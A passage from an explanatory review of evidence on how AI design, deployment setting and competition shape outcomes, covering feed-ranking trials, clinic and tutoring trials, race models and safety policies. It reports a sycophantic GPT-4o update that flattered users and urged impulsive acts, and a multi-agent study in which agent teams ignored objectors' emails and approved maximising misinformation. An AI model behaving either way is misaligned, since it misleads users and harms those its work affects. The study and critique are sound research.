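Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that these shifts equal about three years of the long-run change in American partisan feeling. Both shifts are imprecisely estimated, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite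 directions, as the theory predicted, which makes it less likely that the results are due to chance. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but this had faded by the final survey. Neither experiment had a significant effect on time spent, posting, resharing or likes.

A week of treatment cannot show whether people get used to the new feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The trial compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of them from a competition among researchers. One promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. Others inserted reliable news, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts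 that contradicted political stereotypes.

On average, the five new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. In the United States that gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly fewer good experiences. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

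This trial ran longer and tested more designs than the other feed trials, and its main effect was tiny. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones saw the ordinary ranking there, which probably diluted the effect. Even so, the result makes it less likely that feed design explains much of American political hostility. Even a large trial can struggle to distinguish an effect this small from zero, so some "null" findings rule out little.

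### What individual trials miss

In all these trials, millions of people kept the old ranking while a few thousand got a new one. Their friends still chose what to reshare from feeds that used the old ranking, and people who write posts for a living still wrote for the old algorithm.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20% of all posts are hostile and engagement ranking raises their share of what people see to 40%. A trial moves a few users to a neutral ranking. They now see 20%, so the measured effect is 20 percentage points. If the platform moved everyone, hostile posts would attract less attention, and writers might produce fewer of them until only 10% of posts were hostile. The effect would then be 30 points. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects from platform-wide adoption for this reason. But writers could also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards, which would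 shrink the effect.

Platforms do change their rankings for everyone. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, a 2025 study of Facebook's feed, links such changes to users seeing less news, with low-quality sources losing the most visibility. After Facebook reversed the policy in 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially to low-quality news. Nobody randomised these changes, so other causes are harder to rule out, although according to the study neither the supply of news nor interest in it had declined.

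Simulation is another way to study a whole network. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulated platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile drawn from a survey of American voters. The users could post, repost and follow one another. In the basic version, half of each timeline came from accounts the user followed and half from popular posts by other accounts.

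The platform soon developed familiar problems. Users mostly followed people from their own party. The top 10% of users had 75 to 80% of all followers, and more partisan users attracted slightly more attention. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six redesigns, each in a more extreme form than a real company would be likely to adopt:

- A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But the link between partisanship and attention grew stronger.
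- Promoting reasoned and empathetic posts weakened that link and slightly increased ties between the parties, while concentrating attention on fewer posts.
- Playing down popular posts reduced inequality somewhat, without affecting the other two problems.
- Showing people more posts from the other party made little difference, and neither did hiding follower counts or hiding users' biographies.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come more from the basic structure of social media, in which emotional reposting determines who gains followers, than from the ranking algorithm. They write that the problems arose without any recommendation algorithm. That claim is hard to reconcile with their model, because half of the posts in the basic timeline were selected for popularity. When they removed that selection, inequality fell sharply. Their conclusion is better supported for political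 sorting, which the chronological feed did not reduce.

The bigger doubt is whether language models behave like people. A model that has read about partisan echo chambers may play a partisan by acting out the stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg, who present their findings as a starting point, got similar patterns from three different models, but all three learned from similar human writing. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, a 2026 simulation with 13,835 agents, adding verified news to feeds increased engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study of real people. Moving the news to prominent positions increased engagement further. This is limited support for simulations of polarization, because predicting whether people will click on a story is easier than predicting whom they will come to hate.

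### A health programme that predicted cost

Unlike a feed, which affects opinions gradually, a hospital scoring system can decide in a single step whether someone gets help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as more nursing attention and easier appointments. At the hospital they examined, patients in the top 3% of risk scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

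The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

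They then trained new versions on the same patients' records and changed only the label, the quantity the software learned to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The hospital and its budget were also the same in both calculations.

This is unusually direct evidence that one design choice can change who gets help. However, the researchers recalculated scores from past records rather than running a field trial, so they could show who would have qualified but not whether anyone would have become healthier. That would also depend on how well the programme worked and on whether doctors had time for the patients it selected.

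The software was aligned in the sense used here, because it accurately predicted what its makers had chosen to predict. The fault lay in the choice of target, which institutions did a lot to shape. Health systems ran these programmes partly to save money, so future cost seemed a reasonable target. Insurance claims also record every payment, but they show an illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Even the gap between cost and need came from outside the software, because unequal treatment had kept spending on sick Black patients low.

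The manufacturer, unlike the patients, could change the label. A hospital could lower its threshold, ask doctors to look beyond the score or buy another product, but only if it knew about the problem. Doctors at this hospital corrected for some of the bias when they chose patients, but by much less than a new label would have. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause because they had access to the scores, costs and medical records together, which few outsiders get. They then worked with the manufacturer, and a version that combined predictions of cost and health reduced the measured bias by 84%.

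Changing the design was the most effective remedy, and it appears to have cost little compared with reforming access to health care. But it left the unequal access in place, and it could happen only after someone with the right data looked for the problem and the company agreed to act.

### From feeds to general-purpose models

The feed trials and the health-cost study concern narrow software. Researchers can say exactly what they changed, because a ranker only orders posts and a risk score only orders patients. A general-purpose language model uses the same weights to answer medical questions, write code and comfort lonely people. Retraining it to improve at one task can change how it does the others, as Betley's experiment with insecure code showed. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot, but the result would reflect every difference between the versions, including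 ones nobody had noticed.

The sizes of the effects don't carry over to advanced AI either. Changing the order of posts by people a user mostly chose to follow is a mild intervention. A model that writes the text, remembers earlier conversations and adapts to one person might have a stronger influence, though someone who uses it twice a month for help with spreadsheets might not be affected at all. Neither the small effects on polarization nor the large effect of the health-cost label is evidence for or against Yudkowsky and Soares's fear that people could lose control of a capable system, since X's feed algorithm doesn't make plans to avoid being switched off.

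The practical lessons about testing apply more directly. Developers update commercial chatbots without warning, just as Meta changed its feed in the middle of a trial, so an outside researcher may not know which model her participants used last month. Running an open-weight model on her own computers would keep the weights fixed, but most people use other models. The asymmetry that Gauthier and colleagues found is also a reason to recruit people who have never used a chatbot, though there are fewer of them every month.

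## Trials that kept the model and changed the setting

A school that buys access to a chatbot can't retrain it, but it can decide what the chatbot shows pupils and when. Researchers can test decisions like these by keeping the model the same and changing the setting, the reverse of the feed experiments. The results bear directly on the view that deployment matters most.

### The argument for deployment

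Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, divide the path from laboratory to society into four steps. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider process by which use spreads, and it may require firms, norms and laws to change. Each step happens at its own pace, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in people's lives.

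They use electrification as their historical comparison. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the effects of electricity still did not appear in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and their main example is the Epic sepsis tool. Faults like its reliance on earlier antibiotic prescriptions are hard to find in a complex model with many inputs, so careful organisations are slow to adopt one. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

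The example supports the deployment view less clearly than they suggest, because the fault was in the tool's design. More nurses or better procedures might have limited the damage, but they couldn't have made its early warnings reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, and the later essay explains why. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarise her public posts and then to write her a friendly, persuasive email. Marketing departments ask for the same things every day. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps, and the model doesn't have that information. If the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, marketers lose a useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training.

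This argument is convincing for misuse in which each step looks innocent, but less so for faults that appear without an attacker, such as the dangerous advice Betley's retrained model gave in reply to ordinary questions. A more accurate claim is that safety depends on the combination of model and context, which leaves open how much each contributes.

### A safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024, Penda gave its officers a button that sent their visit notes to a language model for comment. The officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

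Penda then rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, to run automatically. Whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines. The officer still makes every decision, but she now sees a green tick, a yellow bell that she may open, or a red pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing.

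*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much depended on small choices. Penda first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and felt awkward taking it back. Before Penda added the green tick, officers waited in case a warning was about to appear. When many officers used the tool at once, the advice came too late to be useful, until engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

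From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave access to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the first month, they had training but no further encouragement. From 1 March, Penda added what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Experienced peers coached the others, and managers tracked how often visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Each officer learned how her rate compared with her colleagues'.

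At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. (For officers without access, the software recorded warnings but didn't show them.) The rate later fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

Independent doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, checked a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. The table shows how much less often officers with access made errors.

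| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so Korom and colleagues take the larger reductions as evidence for active deployment. That is plausible, but Penda didn't randomise the coaching. By March the officers had also had a month of practice, and engineers had fixed the delays and revised the instructions to the model. Most of these changes count as deployment, but the study can't show which helped. Chance is also hard to exclude. If the true effect on treatment errors had been the same in both periods, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time, by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals.

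OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors, who often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. The doctors also judged the written record rather than the patient. Adding a missing detail to clear a red warning improves the record even if the officer's care is no better, so the managers' measure could have become another proxy that people learn to satisfy. It is somewhat reassuring that the doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red treatment warning, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green tick.

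Penda also called patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients didn't respond.

### A second trial that followed the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the same tool made patients healthier. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 officers in Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it, and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed.

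Treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and one clinic contributed 329 patients to the first group but only 24 to the second. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

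The records did improve. In the 2,000 that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were more than 70% higher with the tool. The better decisions in the records may have had little room to improve patients' outcomes, since treatment failed for only about one in fifty. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost, but the researchers chose to examine this saving only after the trial.

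Agweyu and colleagues also report how often officers followed the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of their choices unjustified.

This trial added no incentives for officers to use the tool. Coaching might not have produced a benefit for patients, though, because the earlier study included it and found no significant effect on patients either. The trial also began only four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in its control group may already have learned from the tool. Korom and colleagues had seen signs of such learning, because officers with access began to trigger fewer red warnings in the first place.

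Penda may also have been an unusually difficult place to show a benefit. In 2019 and 2020 it had added simple decision trees to its records, with reminders for common conditions. These and other efforts to improve quality raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the same model could help more in a less organised clinic. That seems likely if the staff read the warnings, but in a clinic with disorganised records they may not.

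### One model behind two tutors

The Penda trials compared officers who had the tool with officers who didn't. A better way to test whether the setting changes a model's effect is to randomly assign people to use the same model in one of two settings. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4 in school mathematics.

The trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it consisted of four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT with an instruction to act as a maths tutor. A third had GPT Tutor, which used input from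 teachers. It guided pupils with hints instead of giving them answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

Pupils performed better during practice when they had access to the model. When they later worked without it, those who had used GPT Base, the unrestricted version, got grades 17% lower than those who had never had access. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor avoided most of this loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

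The school, the model and the subject were the same for both AI groups, and pupils got their version at random, so the difference between the groups comes from deployment. This difference also fits the argument that harm depends on context. A complete worked solution helps a teacher preparing an answer sheet, but it can stop a pupil from learning to solve the problem.

However, GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in more than one way, so the trial can't show whether the hints or the teachers' input mattered more. GPT Tutor removed most of the loss, but that doesn't make it better than a textbook. The trial covered four sessions in one school, and pupils who use such a tool for years might learn to use it better or come to depend on it more.

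### One agent or a team

The setting also includes how many copies of a model work together and how they divide the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents on the same tasks, with every agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

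Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a business plan. They came from cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies, so each offered an obvious way to make money by harming people. For example, one task was to find ways to raise a regional bank's profits, and it came from a case about discriminatory lending. Another model graded the plans for business value and how well they followed Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic trains its models to follow.

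In the other two tasks, the agents had to write software, which the researchers could score by running it. One program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. It got a business score for keeping costs low and an ethics score for missing few cases. The other program chose news articles to recommend. False stories attracted more readers, so the program could increase views by recommending them.

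On average, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which plans came from teams agreed with the grading model, giving the teams' plans an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' plans 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused the task more often, which raised their ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

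The agents' messages suggest how this happened. A manager agent split up the work, and an agent with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, didn't consider who might get hurt. Some agents with broader jobs raised objections, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, even though it had written a more balanced program itself. Adding simple reviews didn't close the gap, and changing the team's structure made little difference across 90 randomly chosen arrangements.

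Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, so theirs is one of the few studies that vary both the model and its setting. The table shows how much the ethics score changed from a single agent to a team of agents.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

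In the sepsis task, the arrangement of agents mattered a good deal with Opus 4.1 but hardly at all with Opus 4.5, so a trial of only one model would not have shown that the effect depends on the model.

In the invented hospital example, better design helped most where institutions were strong. The sepsis task shows the opposite pattern. The newer model raised the ethics score by only 0.024 for a single agent but by 0.171 for a team, so better design mostly made up for a riskier arrangement. In the same study's news task, the newer model raised the single-agent and team scores by 0.213 each, so the effects of model and arrangement were additive.

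Opus 4.5 differs from Opus 4.1 in many ways, so nobody can tell from these results which change in training helped. The gap didn't appear consistently with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini followed the teamwork instructions poorly. All the tasks deliberately set profit against ethics, and none involved a real client or patient.

Großmann uses this and similar studies to argue that alignment does not "compose", meaning that aligned agents can form a group that isn't aligned. He grants that the studies define alignment differently. In one, an agent counts as aligned if it sticks to its own default opinion, which has little to do with following a constitution. He also grants that none of the studies establishes that the individual agents were fully aligned before they began to interact.

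The second limit is more serious, because if the individual agents already had faults, a group that behaves badly doesn't prove that good agents can form a bad group. Shen's results support the narrower conclusion that good behaviour in a test of one agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a team. That is still enough reason for a hospital to test the whole arrangement it plans to use. Großmann also cites Bajaj and colleagues (2026), who found that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially alter a group's decision even when the models and prompts stay the same.

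### How quickly AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. This prediction is separate from the claim about what determines AI's effects. Even if AI reached every workplace within two years, whether it did good or harm could still depend on how each workplace used it. But if it spreads that fast, managers and regulators will have less time to find out which uses do harm.

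Adoption is hard to measure, as a survey from August 2024 shows. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most people used AI rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

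Both ends of that range imply that AI raises output by about 25% during the hours people use it (0.125/0.5 and 0.875/3.5). At the same rate, if people used AI for a fifth of their working hours, productivity would rise by 5% even if the models did not improve. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to economic effects. Hours of use are a better guide, though they could miss much of the work of agents that run unattended.

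Penda's experience counts partly against the prediction. Mistakes in primary care are dangerous, and Kenya's health ministry approved the study. Yet Penda went from a button that officers could ignore to an automatic check for half of them in less than a year. By early 2025 the system was calling the model more than 8,000 times a day.

Other parts of Penda's history fit the prediction well. Penda had introduced electronic records in 2017 and automatic reminders two years later, so its fast year followed seven years of preparation. A clinic with paper records couldn't copy it quickly. Installing the tool also changed little at first. During the first month, officers who could see the red warnings left almost as many unresolved as officers who couldn't. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, Penda had adopted the tool before its officers had changed how they worked.

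Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people and institutions shape AI's effects, but objects that institutions also change in response to AI. Many public bodies rely on the effort of writing a comment or an application to keep the number manageable. If writing with AI takes almost no effort, submissions can overwhelm an office that has adopted no AI at all, so slow adoption doesn't protect an institution when people outside it adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could be too late to act if adoption is very rapid, and they consider the adoption rate of new applications important to watch.

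### What a fixed model leaves out

The clinic trials used GPT-4o and the school trial used GPT-4. The trials can show how the setting changes those models' effects, but not what effects a differently designed model would have had in the same setting. A model trained to recognise when a pupil was practising, and to offer hints unprompted, might have done no harm even with the plain interface, because the safeguard would have been part of its design.

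Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. Models that reason at length before answering might have given better advice on hard cases, but too slowly for an officer who was seeing a patient. With a faster and more accurate model, officers might have followed more of the warnings without any coaching. Agweyu and colleagues stress that their result applies to one version of the model and expect newer ones to do better.

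The trials also didn't test bad models. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o to be helpful and harmless, and that training didn't vary within each trial. As Lewontin warned, a factor that doesn't vary explains none of the differences, however much it matters. The value of active deployment depends on good advice. If Penda had unknowingly installed a model that gave harmful advice, coaching officers to follow the model's warnings would have hurt patients.

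Nor do the trials show whether the same kinds of safeguards would restrain a system that could work around them.

A trial that combined two models with two ways of introducing them could measure both effects and their interaction, but it would have to be very large. Measuring the model's main effect means comparing two halves of the sample, while measuring the interaction means comparing differences between quarters of it, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting even a modest difference in rare events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients. Detecting an interaction of that size would take more than 400,000, and Penda's clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year.

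## How competition and regulation shape the design

Penda's clinics and the Turkish school used models that OpenAI had already trained. People at OpenAI chose what to reward in training, which tests to run and when to release the models while other companies were building rival ones. If that competition influences such choices, some of what researchers attribute to design in an experiment is really an effect of the institutions that shaped the design.

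### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

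A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's system works. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 for a team that doesn't care who succeeds to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, both choose complete safety and each wins half the time. A team that lowered its safety by 0.1 would win about 5 percentage points more often, which would raise its expected payoff by about 0.05. But it would also cause a disaster in a tenth of the cases it wins, which would lower its expected payoff by about the same amount. Neither team gains by lowering its safety, so the risk of disaster is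 zero.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9, while a team with 0.4 chooses only 0.2, because it rarely wins and so loses little by making those wins dangerous. The more capable team always finishes first, and the average risk is 33%.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between those capabilities. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. Its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would rather take that small chance of success than let the leader succeed. The leader therefore lowers its own safety level to 0.3, so that the rival can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. The risk of disaster is then 70%, and the average over all possible gaps is 42%.

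The table gives the risk for µ = 2, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk in this model is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but it is sometimes lower when they know everyone's than when they know only their own. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know both teams' capabilities.

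Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 10 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The technology and the engineers' abilities are the same in every row of the table. How safe a system the engineers build depends on how many rivals they have, how much they mind losing and what they know. But the model assumes that any team can make its system completely safe by going slower, an assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

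### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With *m* = 2, a lead of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of winning, and as *m* grows the leader's chance approaches 100%, as in an older model where the leader always wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer in this model than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are close together take fewer precautions, while states that learn they are far apart take more, and the second effect is larger in less decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Einstein's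 remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to develop one.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another simplification, that a disaster harms every competitor equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the danger falls only on the developers who take it. In its model, developers work through many rounds, and the unsafe ones move faster and save money. The choice between these assumptions matters because developers who bear all the harm from their own recklessness have more reason to be careful. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit everyone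 doesn't affect a firm's choice between leading and following. A firm that expects the same danger whoever wins gains nothing by letting a rival win, so even an enormous shared loss doesn't deter it, although sharing the prize might.

That argument is much weaker if a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while watching each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of that research.

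Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race ahead of safety research and by 4% if they keep level with it. Both then do better by keeping level if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 6% a year. But a firm that races alone also takes business from its rival, so a risk just above 6% may not stop it. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At risks in between, either outcome can last, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

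They also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 finding about information. Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous in a single contest because firms can use it only to judge how many corners to cut, but in a long contest they can also use it to catch anyone who breaks an understanding. The long contest seems closer to the situation of real AI companies, which release model after model.

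*Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that the level of risk may matter less than how much it grows with each advance. A severe but constant danger can't stop a race, because going further doesn't increase it.

Some writers object to the idea of an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) denies that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race too. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Hendrix that a single AI race "really falls apart unless you define what it is" (*How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, 2026). American companies lead on various measures of performance, while Chinese companies lead in powerful models that anyone can download and run privately. The idea of a race with one finish line can't account for these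 separate leads, though it may still describe how executives think.

### How a flattering model reached the public

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

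OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several rewards, based on such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

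The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its written specification discouraged the behaviour. Despite the testers' unease, managers released the update because users liked it.

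OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. It later said it would treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when its measurements looked good.

OpenAI measured success in the user trial partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Gao's experiments on over-optimised feedback avoided this problem by keeping a separate gold score.

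This is good evidence that an organisation's choice of rewards and tests can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about competition. OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account, and a company with no competitors might also have trusted its users' approval. The commercial incentive is still fairly clear, since people are more likely to return to a product they like. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who says financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Buyers may not correct this, because they can rarely check what they are buying. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives based on the company's claims about alignment, which nobody had independently evaluated.

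### A pledge to pause

Anthropic, by contrast, explicitly cited competition as a reason for changing a safety rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

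Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The new policy relies instead on a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

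The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

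That fairly corrects anyone who thought the old pledge was unbreakable. It also gives critics a better argument, because it means the pledge was weakest when keeping it would require a sacrifice. If every developer makes its restraint depend on the others' and judges for itself whether they are complying, none of them has to stop.

How much would one company's restraint achieve? Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a rough calculation. Three companies divide their computing power between research that makes models more capable, safety research and customers. A company that arrives first has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all their businesses. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard, the accumulated danger of catastrophe, before a racing company will accept it. The answer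 is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake.

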